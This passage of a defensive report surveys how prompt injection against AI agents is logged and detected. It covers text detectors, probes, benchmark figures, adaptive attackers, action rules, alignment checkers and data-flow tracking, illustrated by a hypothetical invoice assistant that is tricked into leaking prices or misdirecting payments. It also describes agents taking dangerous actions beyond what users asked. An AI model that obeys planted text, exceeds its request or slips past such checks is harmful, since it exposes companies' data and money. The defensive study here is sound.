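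Microsoft 365 Copilot has an audit log, and Amazon Bedrock can log the requests that applications send to its models. The open standard OpenTelemetry includes naming conventions for such records in generative AI applications, which makes it easier to combine logs from different products. But a company may still lack the records it needs. A log of only times and user names would show that an employee used the assistant, but not which email the assistant read.

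An owner can find out what an application records with a harmless test. They add a document containing a made-up word to the assistant's collection, ask a question that the document answers, and search the logs for the word and the document's identifier. If the assistant has tools, the test should also include a tool call, to see whether the log keeps the call's arguments. The test is worth repeating after updates, and searching the logs again a few months later shows how long the records last.

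### The cost of keeping prompts

An application sends the whole context window with each request, so logging every request in full stores the same text many times. Suppose the assistant's system prompt and tool descriptions take 8 kilobytes and an invoice email takes 4. The contract search adds 6 kilobytes, and the results of the next two tool calls add 1 each. The four requests for an ordinary invoice then contain 12, 18, 19 and 20 kilobytes, or 69 altogether. At 100 invoices a day, that is about 2.5 gigabytes a year, which costs very little to store.

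Long tasks produce much larger logs. If the first request contains *c* kilobytes, and each later request repeats the previous one and adds *a* kilobytes, then *n* requests contain *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 kilobytes in total. An agent that makes 200 requests in one task, starting at 12 kilobytes and adding 5 each time, would produce about 102 megabytes of logs. Storing each piece of text once, and logging only its fingerprint after that, reduces this to about 1 megabyte without losing any text.

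Privacy is the harder problem, because a full log of the invoice assistant would gradually become a second copy of its mailbox and contract store, readable by a different set of people. Such records can be stolen, as Notion's transcripts were from Fireworks AI. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel application that books a flight correctly but saves the customer's card number and security code in its log. They recommend measuring what share of sensitive fields the application masks before saving, and logging who reads the logs.

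Masking can also destroy evidence. If the wholesaler removes every bank account number from its log, an investigator can't see that the number in a payment draft differed from the one in the contract. The application could instead replace each number with a fingerprint computed with a secret key. Identical numbers would still produce the same fingerprint, but someone who stole the log without the key couldn't recover the numbers by trying every possible one.

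Deleting logs quickly protects privacy but makes slow attacks harder to trace. The Drift intrusion began months before the known thefts, and a planted memory can remain unused for just as long. A reasonable compromise is to keep identifiers, tool calls and fingerprints for a year or more, and full prompts for a few weeks. Once the prompts are deleted, an investigator could still trace the path of an attack but could no longer replay it.

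### The NCSC's advice on monitoring agents

The NCSC issued its advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The agency is still preparing formal guidance to replace that advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency recommends logging, auditing and monitoring agents as part of security operations, and making each action attributable to a particular system or user. The wholesaler's assistant would therefore need its own identity in the mail system. If it shared an account with the clerks, the log couldn't show whether the assistant or a clerk had sent message 319. When an assistant acts for many employees, the log should identify both the assistant and the employee it acted for in each action.

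The NCSC also advises owners to make their agents' traffic easy for outside organisations to recognise, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. A supplier that received strange requests would then know whom to contact. But a name alone is weak identification because anyone can copy it, as the visitor posing as GrokBot did.

In the same article, Harshil Parikh of the security vendor Checkmarx says the NCSC wants companies to monitor agents as they monitor users, and calls such monitoring "the part nobody budgets for". Agents also work nights and weekends, when a company like the wholesaler may have nobody watching.

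The NCSC says owners should always be able to halt an agent immediately. That helps with an attack that lasts for hours, but in the hostile invoice attack, the stolen prices left the company 11 seconds after the supplier's email arrived. In earlier guidance, the NCSC warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). If the application held each reply for ten minutes, a log check could stop the message, and suppliers would hardly notice the delay.

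## How well do detectors that read the text work?

A prompt-injection detector checks text for signs of an attack, usually before the text enters the context window. The wholesaler could run one on every invoice and every tool result. When the detector flags a text, the application can drop it, stop the task or ask a clerk to review it.

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and it depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector.

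### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | The text | The rules that the text matches, if any |
| Trained classifier | The text, often in pieces | A score from 0 to 1 |
| Judge | The text, a question about it and sometimes the user's request | A verdict or score, sometimes with a reason |
| Probe | A model's internal activations while it processes the text | A score or a yes-or-no label |

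Pattern matching compares the text with phrases from known attacks. It is quick, and an analyst can see which rule caused an alarm, but no list covers every wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a detector called prompt-shield, reports that matching caught at most 35 to 45% of subtle indirect injections on three outside test sets. Some products instead measure how similar a text's meaning is to that of stored attacks.

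A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless texts. It scores each text, and any score above a threshold set by the owner counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

A judge is a general language model prompted to answer a question, such as whether a document tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. It can take the user's request into account, which most classifiers can't. But the attacker's text enters the judge's context window, so the attacker can try to steer the judge as well as the assistant.

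A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognize which activations tend to go with attacks. Activations are the numbers that a model calculates at each layer while processing text. The wholesaler rents its model and receives only text from the provider, so it would have to run a second, open model to use a probe.

### LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, compared three open-source products that use most of these methods. They built an assistant that answers questions about documents, then wrote 11,000 prompts and checked that these made it reveal its system prompt. They added 1,000 ordinary requests to measure false alarms.

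| Product | Methods | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Classifier | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff | Phrases, similarity to stored attacks, judge, canary token | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | Phrases, similarity to stored attacks, classifier, canary token | 83.8% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard and Vigil use the same classifier, made by the company Protect AI, so much of the difference between them comes from how they use its score. LLM Guard raises an alarm at a score of 0.92. Vigil requires a score of 0.98 and also requires the text to resemble a stored attack. Without the second requirement, Vigil's classifier had a recall of 98.6% and a false positive rate of 5.0%. Adding it removed the false alarms, but Vigil then missed about one attack in six.

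Rebuff's result comes from an improved version. Its canary check, which looks in the answer for a word planted in the system prompt, caught almost nothing as shipped and worked only after Gakh and Bahsi added instructions to the system prompt. Rebuff's judge flagged half of the harmless requests when it ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and 2.1% when it ran on GPT-4o. The researchers got malicious prompts past the judge with either model.

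Vigil raised no false alarms in 1,000 requests, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a company that checks a million texts a day would get about 3,000 false alarms daily. The comparison tested only attacks that a user typed to the assistant, so it is a poor guide to how these products would handle an attack in a document, such as an invoice.

### Why probes fail on unfamiliar text

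In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% when the test and training questions came from the same collections. On two collections of harmful requests not used in training, the probes detected between 0% and 43.4% of the requests. Larger models gave no clear improvement.

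To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers removed the harmful content from questions but kept the sentence structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points, to as low as 8.0%, because the probes labelled many of these harmless questions as harmful. When the researchers reworded the harmless questions to no longer follow the original phrasing, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%.

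The probes had therefore learned the phrasing of the harmful questions more than their meaning. A much simpler program that counts words and short phrases reached 84 to 100% accuracy on familiar collections without access to a model's activations.

These figures are for harmful requests, not planted instructions, so they do not carry over directly to prompt injection. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a probe on injections that wait for a trigger before they take effect. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 13.4% of them. Meta's classifier Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7%, and another classifier, PIGuard, caught 40.5%. The probe may have been at a disadvantage because it read the activations of a separate, smaller model instead of the agent's own.

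### What detectors catch inside an agent

An agent's detector often has to check calendar entries, lists of transactions or product records. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors and two judges on this kind of text. Liu used the tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and chat) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline). Liu first replayed the calls without injections, so every alarm was false, and then planted attacks in the data and replayed them again. A third set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code with attacks inserted.

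The first three numeric columns show recall with the threshold set so that 1% of harmless texts cause an alarm. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each detector would stop at its default threshold.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
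| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | Not reported |

The Protect AI classifier, which LLM Guard and Vigil use, caught nearly all of Gakh and Bahsi's attacks. Here, it caught only one AgentDojo injection in 200 and would have stopped more than two thirds of the harmless tasks. PIGuard did almost as badly on AgentDojo, where it gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00.

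PIGuard achieved its excellent result on BIPIA because its published training data contain 1,116 BIPIA texts, though none of the attacks in the half that Liu used for the main test. PIGuard was also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside product records. It caught those 53 no more often than the nine it had not been trained on (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both sets of agent tasks, showed no overlap with any of the tests, but its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results. A company should therefore look for a detector trained on texts in the same format as the company's own.

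Recall would probably be lower in real use than in the table, because Liu picked each threshold using the test texts and the attacks did not adapt to the detector.

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) tested Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 examples at its default threshold. The larger version missed 93.2% of the attacks and flagged 10.0% of the harmless texts. About 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA, where Liu also found Prompt Guard 2 weak, and this may explain why the result looks far worse than Liu's. The best detector in the test was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acting as a judge, which missed 17.1% of the attacks and flagged 13.0% of the harmless texts.

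PIGuard again did very well in Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia's *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark by researchers who don't sell detectors. It caught 92.1% of the injections in two public collections and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.6% but flagged 14.4% of harmless texts. No general model acting as a judge caught more than 69.2%, though the researchers had asked the judges to look for harm, not injections. This test is a poor basis for choosing PIGuard to protect an agent like those in AgentDojo, where it would do much worse.

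Detectors also do poorly on long documents. In *LongPIBench* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless inputs, depending on the task, and several other detectors flagged either everything or nothing. One possible reason for the false positives is that detectors often split a long text into pieces and flag the whole text if any piece looks suspicious. If each piece has a false positive rate *f* and errors are independent, a document of *k* pieces has a false positive rate of 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With *f* = 1% and *k* = 50, the rate is about 40%.

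Independent figures are harder to find for the closed filters that Microsoft and Google sell to cloud customers. Liu left out closed commercial detectors. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft paper, explains that even the operator of such a service may not know its accuracy, because privacy promises can prevent staff from reading customers' text. The paper used three open filters, from IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI, as stand-ins. Averaged over 13 collections, which mix injections with harmful requests and harmless text, these filters missed 46 to 59% of what they should have flagged and had false positive rates of 6 to 10%.

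The Microsoft team's remedy is another model that estimates whether each of the filter's decisions was right, without a person seeing the text. It helped a lot on some collections and not at all on others. A customer with access to its own documents can more easily run a few thousand harmless ones through the filter and count the false alarms.

### Ten attacks among a million documents

Suppose a company's applications read a million documents a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless documents, so its precision is 0.09%. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take 21 people working eight hours a day.

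In general, if a share *π* of documents is malicious, a detector with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* has a precision of *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)). When *π* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *r*. In this example, perfect recall would add one true alarm a day, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would remove 9,000 false ones but still leave precision at only 0.9%.

A second check on the flagged documents can help much more. The table shows what happens if a judge examines each alarm and the company keeps only those the judge confirms.

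| First detector's false positive rate | Second check | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 90% recall, 1% false positives | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 90% recall, 1% false positives | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| 1% | 82.9% recall, 13.0% false positives | 7.5 | 1,300 | 0.6% |

The last row uses GPT-5.5's error rates from the eBay test, and its result is much worse. Every row with a second check assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both could misclassify a newsletter that quotes an attack.

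Speed is the main reason not to send everything to the judge. In eBay's setup, the judge took 3.9 seconds per text and Prompt Guard 2 took about 0.04 seconds. At that rate, the judge would need 45 days of processing time to check a million documents, spread over many simultaneous requests, and about 11 hours to check 10,000 alarms.

But the judge can't catch an attack that the first detector lets through. Lan and colleagues found that for the whole system to miss no more than 1% of attacks, they would have to treat more than 91.8% of all texts as uncertain and pass them to the judge. This was true of each first detector they tried, and the system still flagged over 40% of the harmless texts. Many of those false alarms occurred because they had set the judge to miss as few attacks as possible. Their test set also consisted mostly of attacks, so the numbers would be different for a normal stream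 of documents.

Running a low-compute detector before a more demanding one can reduce computation when the first detector suits the attacks. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), such a first check avoided 33.8 to 42.2% of the calls to Meta's Llama Guard filter without lowering its combined score for precision and recall.

The wholesaler receives 100 invoices a day, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about one false alarm a day. Most alarms would still be false, but a clerk could check them all.

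### Why text about attacks causes alarms

Detectors can mistake writing about prompt injection for an attack. An email warning the wholesaler's staff about such attacks might quote a typical one, and only the surrounding sentences make the quotation harmless. A phrase list ignores those sentences, and a classifier may have learned to give them little weight. Google had the same problem when it searched the web for prompt injections and most of the matches were writing about the subject.

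The NotInject test set measures false positives using harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite filter flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Google's ShieldGemma flagged none. However, a filter that never reacts to attack-like words may also miss attacks, and NotInject can't test for that because it contains no attacks.

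Detectors can also misclassify a request because of its form. Waibl and colleagues put harmless requests into formats used for jailbreaks, such as role-play, and Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of them. The customers who wrote such requests would consider these flags mistakes, but a company that wants to block anything resembling a jailbreak might consider some of them correct.

Some false alarms come from the text's formatting rather than its wording. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's tool results and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with hardly any loss of recall. The change takes a developer little work. Even with the labels removed, though, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of the injections at the stricter 1% setting.

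### False facts instead of orders

An attack can be a false statement rather than an instruction. Suppose the supplier of 600 pallets writes on its invoice that the contract price rose to 8 euros per pallet in September, when it is actually still 7. If the assistant accepts this price, it drafts a payment of 4,800 euros instead of 4,200. The sentence looks like ordinary business information, and it might be true in another supplier's invoice.

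Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, call this "task tampering" in *Beyond Instruction Override*. The attacker leaves the agent's task alone but corrupts its result. They count text as an injection, whatever its wording, if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. The supplier has no right to set the contract price, so the false price is an injection. If the supplier lied about something it does have the right to report, they would call that misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to catch.

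The benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated settings: a company's office, a software project and a marketplace that settles disputes between buyers and sellers. In one case, the agent must refund a buyer for a damaged item. The user has told the agent to use the amount in the platform's order record, which is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99.

The researchers kept the case and the harmful result fixed and varied the attacker's argument. The buyer could simply tell the agent to pay the larger sum. He could also invent a refund rule, threaten a costly consequence, claim that the system can't process a smaller amount, misinterpret the figure in the record, or state that the larger sum is the authorised one. This produced 1,343 attacks with one argument each and 90 that combined several. The researchers tested five models on every attack, first without a defence and then with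 each of seven defences.

| Defence | What it does | All attacks | Direct orders | False statements about the current state | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text that comes from tools | 15.6% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
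| DRIFT, isolation only | Detects and removes suspected injections | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks tool calls against a plan | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against a policy | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Requires support for each change in the request or in content it trusts | 9.8% | 8.1% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Accepts important values only from trusted fields | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

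The three middle columns of percentages are attack success rates, averaged over the models. DRIFT's isolation step, the text detector in this group, cut the success of direct orders by 84%, but that of false statements about the current state by only 35%. In a closer look at two of the models, it completely removed about four fifths of the direct orders, but only about three in ten of the texts that misstated a fact or misinterpreted a figure.

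Progent had little effect because the agent used the right tool with the wrong amount. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but it also blocked most harmless tasks, completing only 13.3% of them. The researchers had written the policies for their own settings, and an owner who knew one application well might write better ones.

The benchmark did not include the newest models, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the 17.0% rate does not cover them. The rate could also understate the problem, because every request named the record that should settle the question, and real users often leave that out. For the invoice assistant, the wholesaler could state in the system prompt that prices and account numbers come only from the contract store.

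Detectors can also miss injections that ask for a harmless but unrelated task. In Liu's test on BIPIA, PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and none of the others caught more than 20%.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that attackers who adapt to a detector have beaten most published detectors. Liu cites this paper as a reason to treat every detection rate in the 2026 comparison as an upper bound. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web pages, now includes a test in which a program revises each failed injection and tries again.

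Later work found the same weakness in models used to guard themselves. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and attacked nine sets of defences more than 20,000 times. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The researchers had planted the secrets, so the filter probably had something specific to look for. A competitor's price in an ordinary sentence would be harder to recognise.

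Defenders reply that most attackers are less persistent. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public web pages were mostly copies of a few dozen templates, so even a short phrase list would stop many of them. Detectors also work best on crude attacks. In a very small test in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 flagged all three texts in an obvious jailbreak style but none of the five examples without such wording.

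A detector's alarms may be more useful than its blocking. In the earlier example of 500 attack emails, a detector that stops half of them at random lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to 39%, which is still too high. But it also produces about 250 alarms. Even if the attacker spread the emails over a year, the wholesaler would get roughly two real alarms for every three false ones, a far better ratio than in the example with a million documents.

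An attacker can avoid setting off this warning by practising elsewhere first, which anyone can do if the detector is free to download. Against other attackers, the wholesaler would gain most by sending flagged invoices to a clerk instead of deleting them, and by recording who sent each one. Several alarms about one supplier in a month would justify phoning that supplier and checking what the assistant did with the supplier's earlier mail.

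## How can a hijacked application be recognised by what it does?

An attacker can word a planted instruction in endless ways, but the application can do harm in only a few. It can read sensitive data, send data out, change records or permissions, or spend money. Planted text can make the invoice assistant do these things only through a tool call, which the application's ordinary code carries out. That code can check the call before running it, however the instruction was worded.

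In a small banking simulation in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, the agent sent money to the attacker in four of six attack runs, and it did so in four of six again when a text classifier screened the tool results. In the other two runs, the agent never read the planted text, so it obeyed the text every time it read it. Six runs are too few to prove much, but a rule against paying unknown accounts would not have depended on recognising the text.

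### Rules on sequences of actions

A sequence rule raises an alarm when one task combines actions that are harmless separately. The usual pattern is that an agent reads untrusted content, opens sensitive data and then contacts an outside address. These are Willison's three conditions for data theft, checked while the task runs. The rule needs a record of tool calls with their arguments, linked by a task identifier. The wholesaler could use this one:

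```
before the assistant sends a message:
    if this task has read mail from outside the company
    and this task has opened the contracts of two or more suppliers
    and the recipient is outside the company:
        hold the message
        alert a clerk
```

This rule catches the hostile invoice, because the task read mail from supplier 44, opened four suppliers' contracts and then tried to reply to supplier 44. The application would hold the reply, so the prices would stay in the company.

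It would also flag some legitimate work. Suppose one supplier has bought another and asks when the wholesaler will pay both firms' invoices. The assistant opens both contracts to answer, which meets all three conditions, so a clerk would have to read the reply before releasing it.

The rule misses the impostor who wants payments sent to his own bank account, because the assistant opens only one contract and its reply contains nothing secret. A second rule could compare the account number in each draft with the one in the contract. It would raise a false alarm whenever a supplier had changed banks and nobody had updated the contract, but calling the supplier is worthwhile in that case anyway.

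Google uses rules of this kind for Gemini in its office software. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a central policy engine that controls which tools Gemini may use one after another, cleans web addresses and asks users for confirmation. Staff can change these rules through settings, which is faster than retraining a classifier. The post gives no detection rates, so the only evidence that the rules work is Google's own claim.

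*LivePI* (2026) reports a test of seven rules for an agent with access to email, private information, firewall controls and cryptocurrency wallets. With the rules added, the attack success rate fell to 0%, and the agent lost little performance on a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks. But the researchers who wrote the rules knew which dangers the test contained. An owner who forgot one way for data to leave would get a worse result.

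### Comparing each action with the request

A task-alignment check tests whether the user's request justifies the agent's next action. A language model usually makes the judgment, so the check can catch mismatches between request and action that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, if a user asks for a beach holiday, the agent has no reason to send a summary of the user's chat history to a website.

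*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's version, AlignmentCheck, which reads the agent's written reasoning and stops the agent if its goal changes. In Meta's own tests it caught over 80% of attacks with a false positive rate under 4%. On the AgentDojo tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 18% to 3%. Meta still calls it experimental. One weakness is that planted text can shape the reasoning that AlignmentCheck reads.

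Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company chose to give the checker for its programming agent only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's reasoning. If a file instructs the agent to send passwords to a web address, the checker doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the passwords to go there. However, it can't determine whether a job number came from a real search or the agent made it up.

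The checker first makes a quick decision and blocks anything doubtful. In a slower second pass, the model reasons about only the blocked actions.

| Anthropic's test set | What the rate measures | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' real work | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
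| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The sample included only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

A stress test produced much worse results. According to BestHub's summary of the test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81.0% of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones across 253 actions. The testers used 128 variations of four maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of code, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code allows some kinds of actions without sending them to the checker, and 93 of the 253 never reached it. The checker still missed 70.3%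 of the dangerous actions among the rest. No attacker was involved, so these rates don't measure resistance to prompt injection, but they suggest that a checker that relies on the user's request is much less useful when the request is vague.

Anthropic claims in *Running auto mode in production* that the checker caught more dangerous actions than developers who approved commands by hand. This is believable, since users accept 93% of permission requests, but the evidence again comes from the company that built the tool. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the checker is now on by default for four of the company's plans, while enterprise customers still have to opt in.

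The invoice assistant is even harder to check, because an email starts it and there is no user request to compare its actions with. The wholesaler would have to write down the task: open the sender's contract, draft one payment, and reply with the payment date. A search for every pallet contract clearly falls outside that description. But the check would also raise false alarms for some reasonable favours, such as resending a payment confirmation that a supplier had lost.

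*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combines a check on the agent's actions with a search for the text that led to them. At each step, the agent predicts one to three tools it is likely to use next. If it then calls a different tool, ActGuard hides pieces of the earlier tool results, one at a time, to find which piece made that call more likely. If the agent calls a tool it had predicted, ActGuard looks for the passage that supplied the call's arguments, such as an address or a command. A second model decides whether the passages contain planted instructions. ActGuard removes the passages that this model confirms, and the agent chooses its action again.

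### Tracking data from untrusted sources

The application can also label data by source and track where the data go. It would label a supplier's email "untrusted" and a contract "confidential", and anything derived from either would inherit its label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two uses: keeping untrusted data from influencing tool calls, and keeping confidential data from reaching outsiders. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to work on ordinary software in the 1970s.

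Labels are harder to apply to a language model because any text in the context window can influence its answer. The cautious solution is to give the answer the labels of everything the model received. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents Microsoft's system FIDES, says this "may be overly conservative". At the wholesaler, every payment draft would count as untrusted, because the model writes each one after reading a supplier's email.

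*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with a newer system, NeuroTaint, which tries to work out whether untrusted text really influenced an action.

| Type of case | Cases | Flagged by FIDES | Flagged by NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted data steered the agent indirectly | 40 | 17 | 37 |
| Harmless: untrusted data had no influence | 140 | 94 | 1 |
| Harmless: several sources or overlapping topics | 14 | 9 | 14 |

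NeuroTaint did far better on the first two types, but it flagged all 14 harmless cases of the third. The wholesaler's invoices and contracts discuss the same goods and prices, so they could trigger the same false alarms. NeuroTaint's developers ran this comparison themselves.

The wholesaler could avoid the problem by keeping important values away from the model. The model would write "the account in contract 44" in its tool call, and the application's code would copy the account number from the contract store. Planted text could then not change the number, but it could still get the model to name the wrong contract. The code can check for that by comparing the contract with the sender.

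### The cost to ordinary tasks

Several of these defences looked almost perfect on AgentDojo, where most tasks are predictable. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill can plan from the start to read the file and then send the money. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They built 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require such a change. The tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a prompt to log in on a checkout page. Combining the tasks with planted instructions gave 560 attack cases.

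These are their results for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Defence | What limits the agent | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | A choice of tools made before the task starts | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | A policy on tool use, updated during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | An initial plan, with a check on departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
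| CaMeL | A fixed program written from the user's request | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's zero attack success rate means little here because the agent completed none of its work. Tool Filter often removed tools before the agent discovered that it needed them. Progent's result depended heavily on the model. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 25.0% of the tasks, compared with 51.7% without a defence.

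Two choices limit what the test can show. The researchers used older models because newer ones had probably trained on the standard attack wording. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, so the results don't apply to companies where an employee can approve unexpected steps.

ActGuard did much better on the same tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it cut the attack success rate from 51.1% to 2.1%, and the agent completed 29 of the 60 harmless tasks instead of 28. About 87.5% of the passages it judged malicious were malicious. The average time per task rose from 54 to 106 seconds, a delay that would annoy someone waiting for an answer but would hardly matter when processing an invoice.

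Removing ActGuard's check on arguments raised the attack success rate in the daily-life tasks from 3.0% to 24.5%. All of these figures come from the developers, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Scores for tasks completed during an attack are easy to misinterpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the agent needs, including the contents of the bill it has to pay. No defence could make that task possible, so failing it does not show whether the defence was too strict.

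### Baselines for each identity

A baseline, which is a record of how an application normally behaves, works best if the application has its own identity in each system. The wholesaler's mailbox token is normally used to read about 100 new messages a day, always from the same network address. Someone who used a stolen copy of the token to read thousands of old messages from another address would stand out, even though no rule inside the assistant would have run.

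Most false alarms are likely to come from legitimate changes, such as a rise in invoices at the end of the month, a new supplier or tool, or a new version of the model that searches differently. An attack can also go unnoticed if the intruder was already active when the company recorded its baseline, because the baseline then includes the intruder's activity as normal behaviour.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested which records a detector needs to tell attacked sessions from normal ones. Zavrak trained detectors and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. With tool names, response lengths and a fingerprint of the arguments, the detector reached only 0.64, while the best version with the text of the arguments and responses reached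 0.975.

On the main test set, that version caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. At that rate, the wholesaler would get about seven false alarms a day from 100 invoices. On a second set, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, it caught 64.3% of attacks and flagged 27.4% of normal sessions. Another version of the detector caught just 36.8% of the attacks that changed only the arguments, as the impostor does.

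Zavrak also found that the AUROC of the detector without text rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, because the detector had learned to recognise the tasks. Anyone comparing such products should therefore ask whether the vendor tested on tasks that were new to the detector. Even Zavrak's better figures could be too high. All the attacked sessions in the main set came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so the detector may have learned that model's style.

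Other researchers look at the order of an agent's steps. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks an agent against its usual procedures, and in its developers' tests it outperformed general language models that judged the same records. *TrajAD* (2026) also found that general models struggle to recognise abnormal sequences. Its specially trained model did better and can stop an agent before the next step. But the anomalies it looks for include endless loops and invented arguments, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean an attack.

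### Limits on network destinations

The invoice assistant needs to contact only the gateway, the mail system, the contract store and the accounting system. A firewall can block connections to any other destination and raise an alarm when a program attempts one. If the wholesaler had installed the poisoned LiteLLM release on the assistant's machine, the firewall would have stopped the malware from sending out the stolen keys. False alarms would come mostly from software updates and from service providers that change their addresses.

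The limit does not stop data from leaving through an approved service. In the hostile invoice attack, data left through the company's own mail system. In EchoLeak, they left through the victim's browser, which may be outside the application's firewall.

In an SC World article, an author from the security vendor Sophos recommends a stricter design that gives each tool its own list of permitted destinations. The agent chooses only the tool and its parameters, while a separate program holds the credentials and makes the network request. The author found no single project that offers the whole design. The reasoning is sound, but it comes from a vendor and the article contains no measurements to support it.

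### Canary tokens and spending alarms

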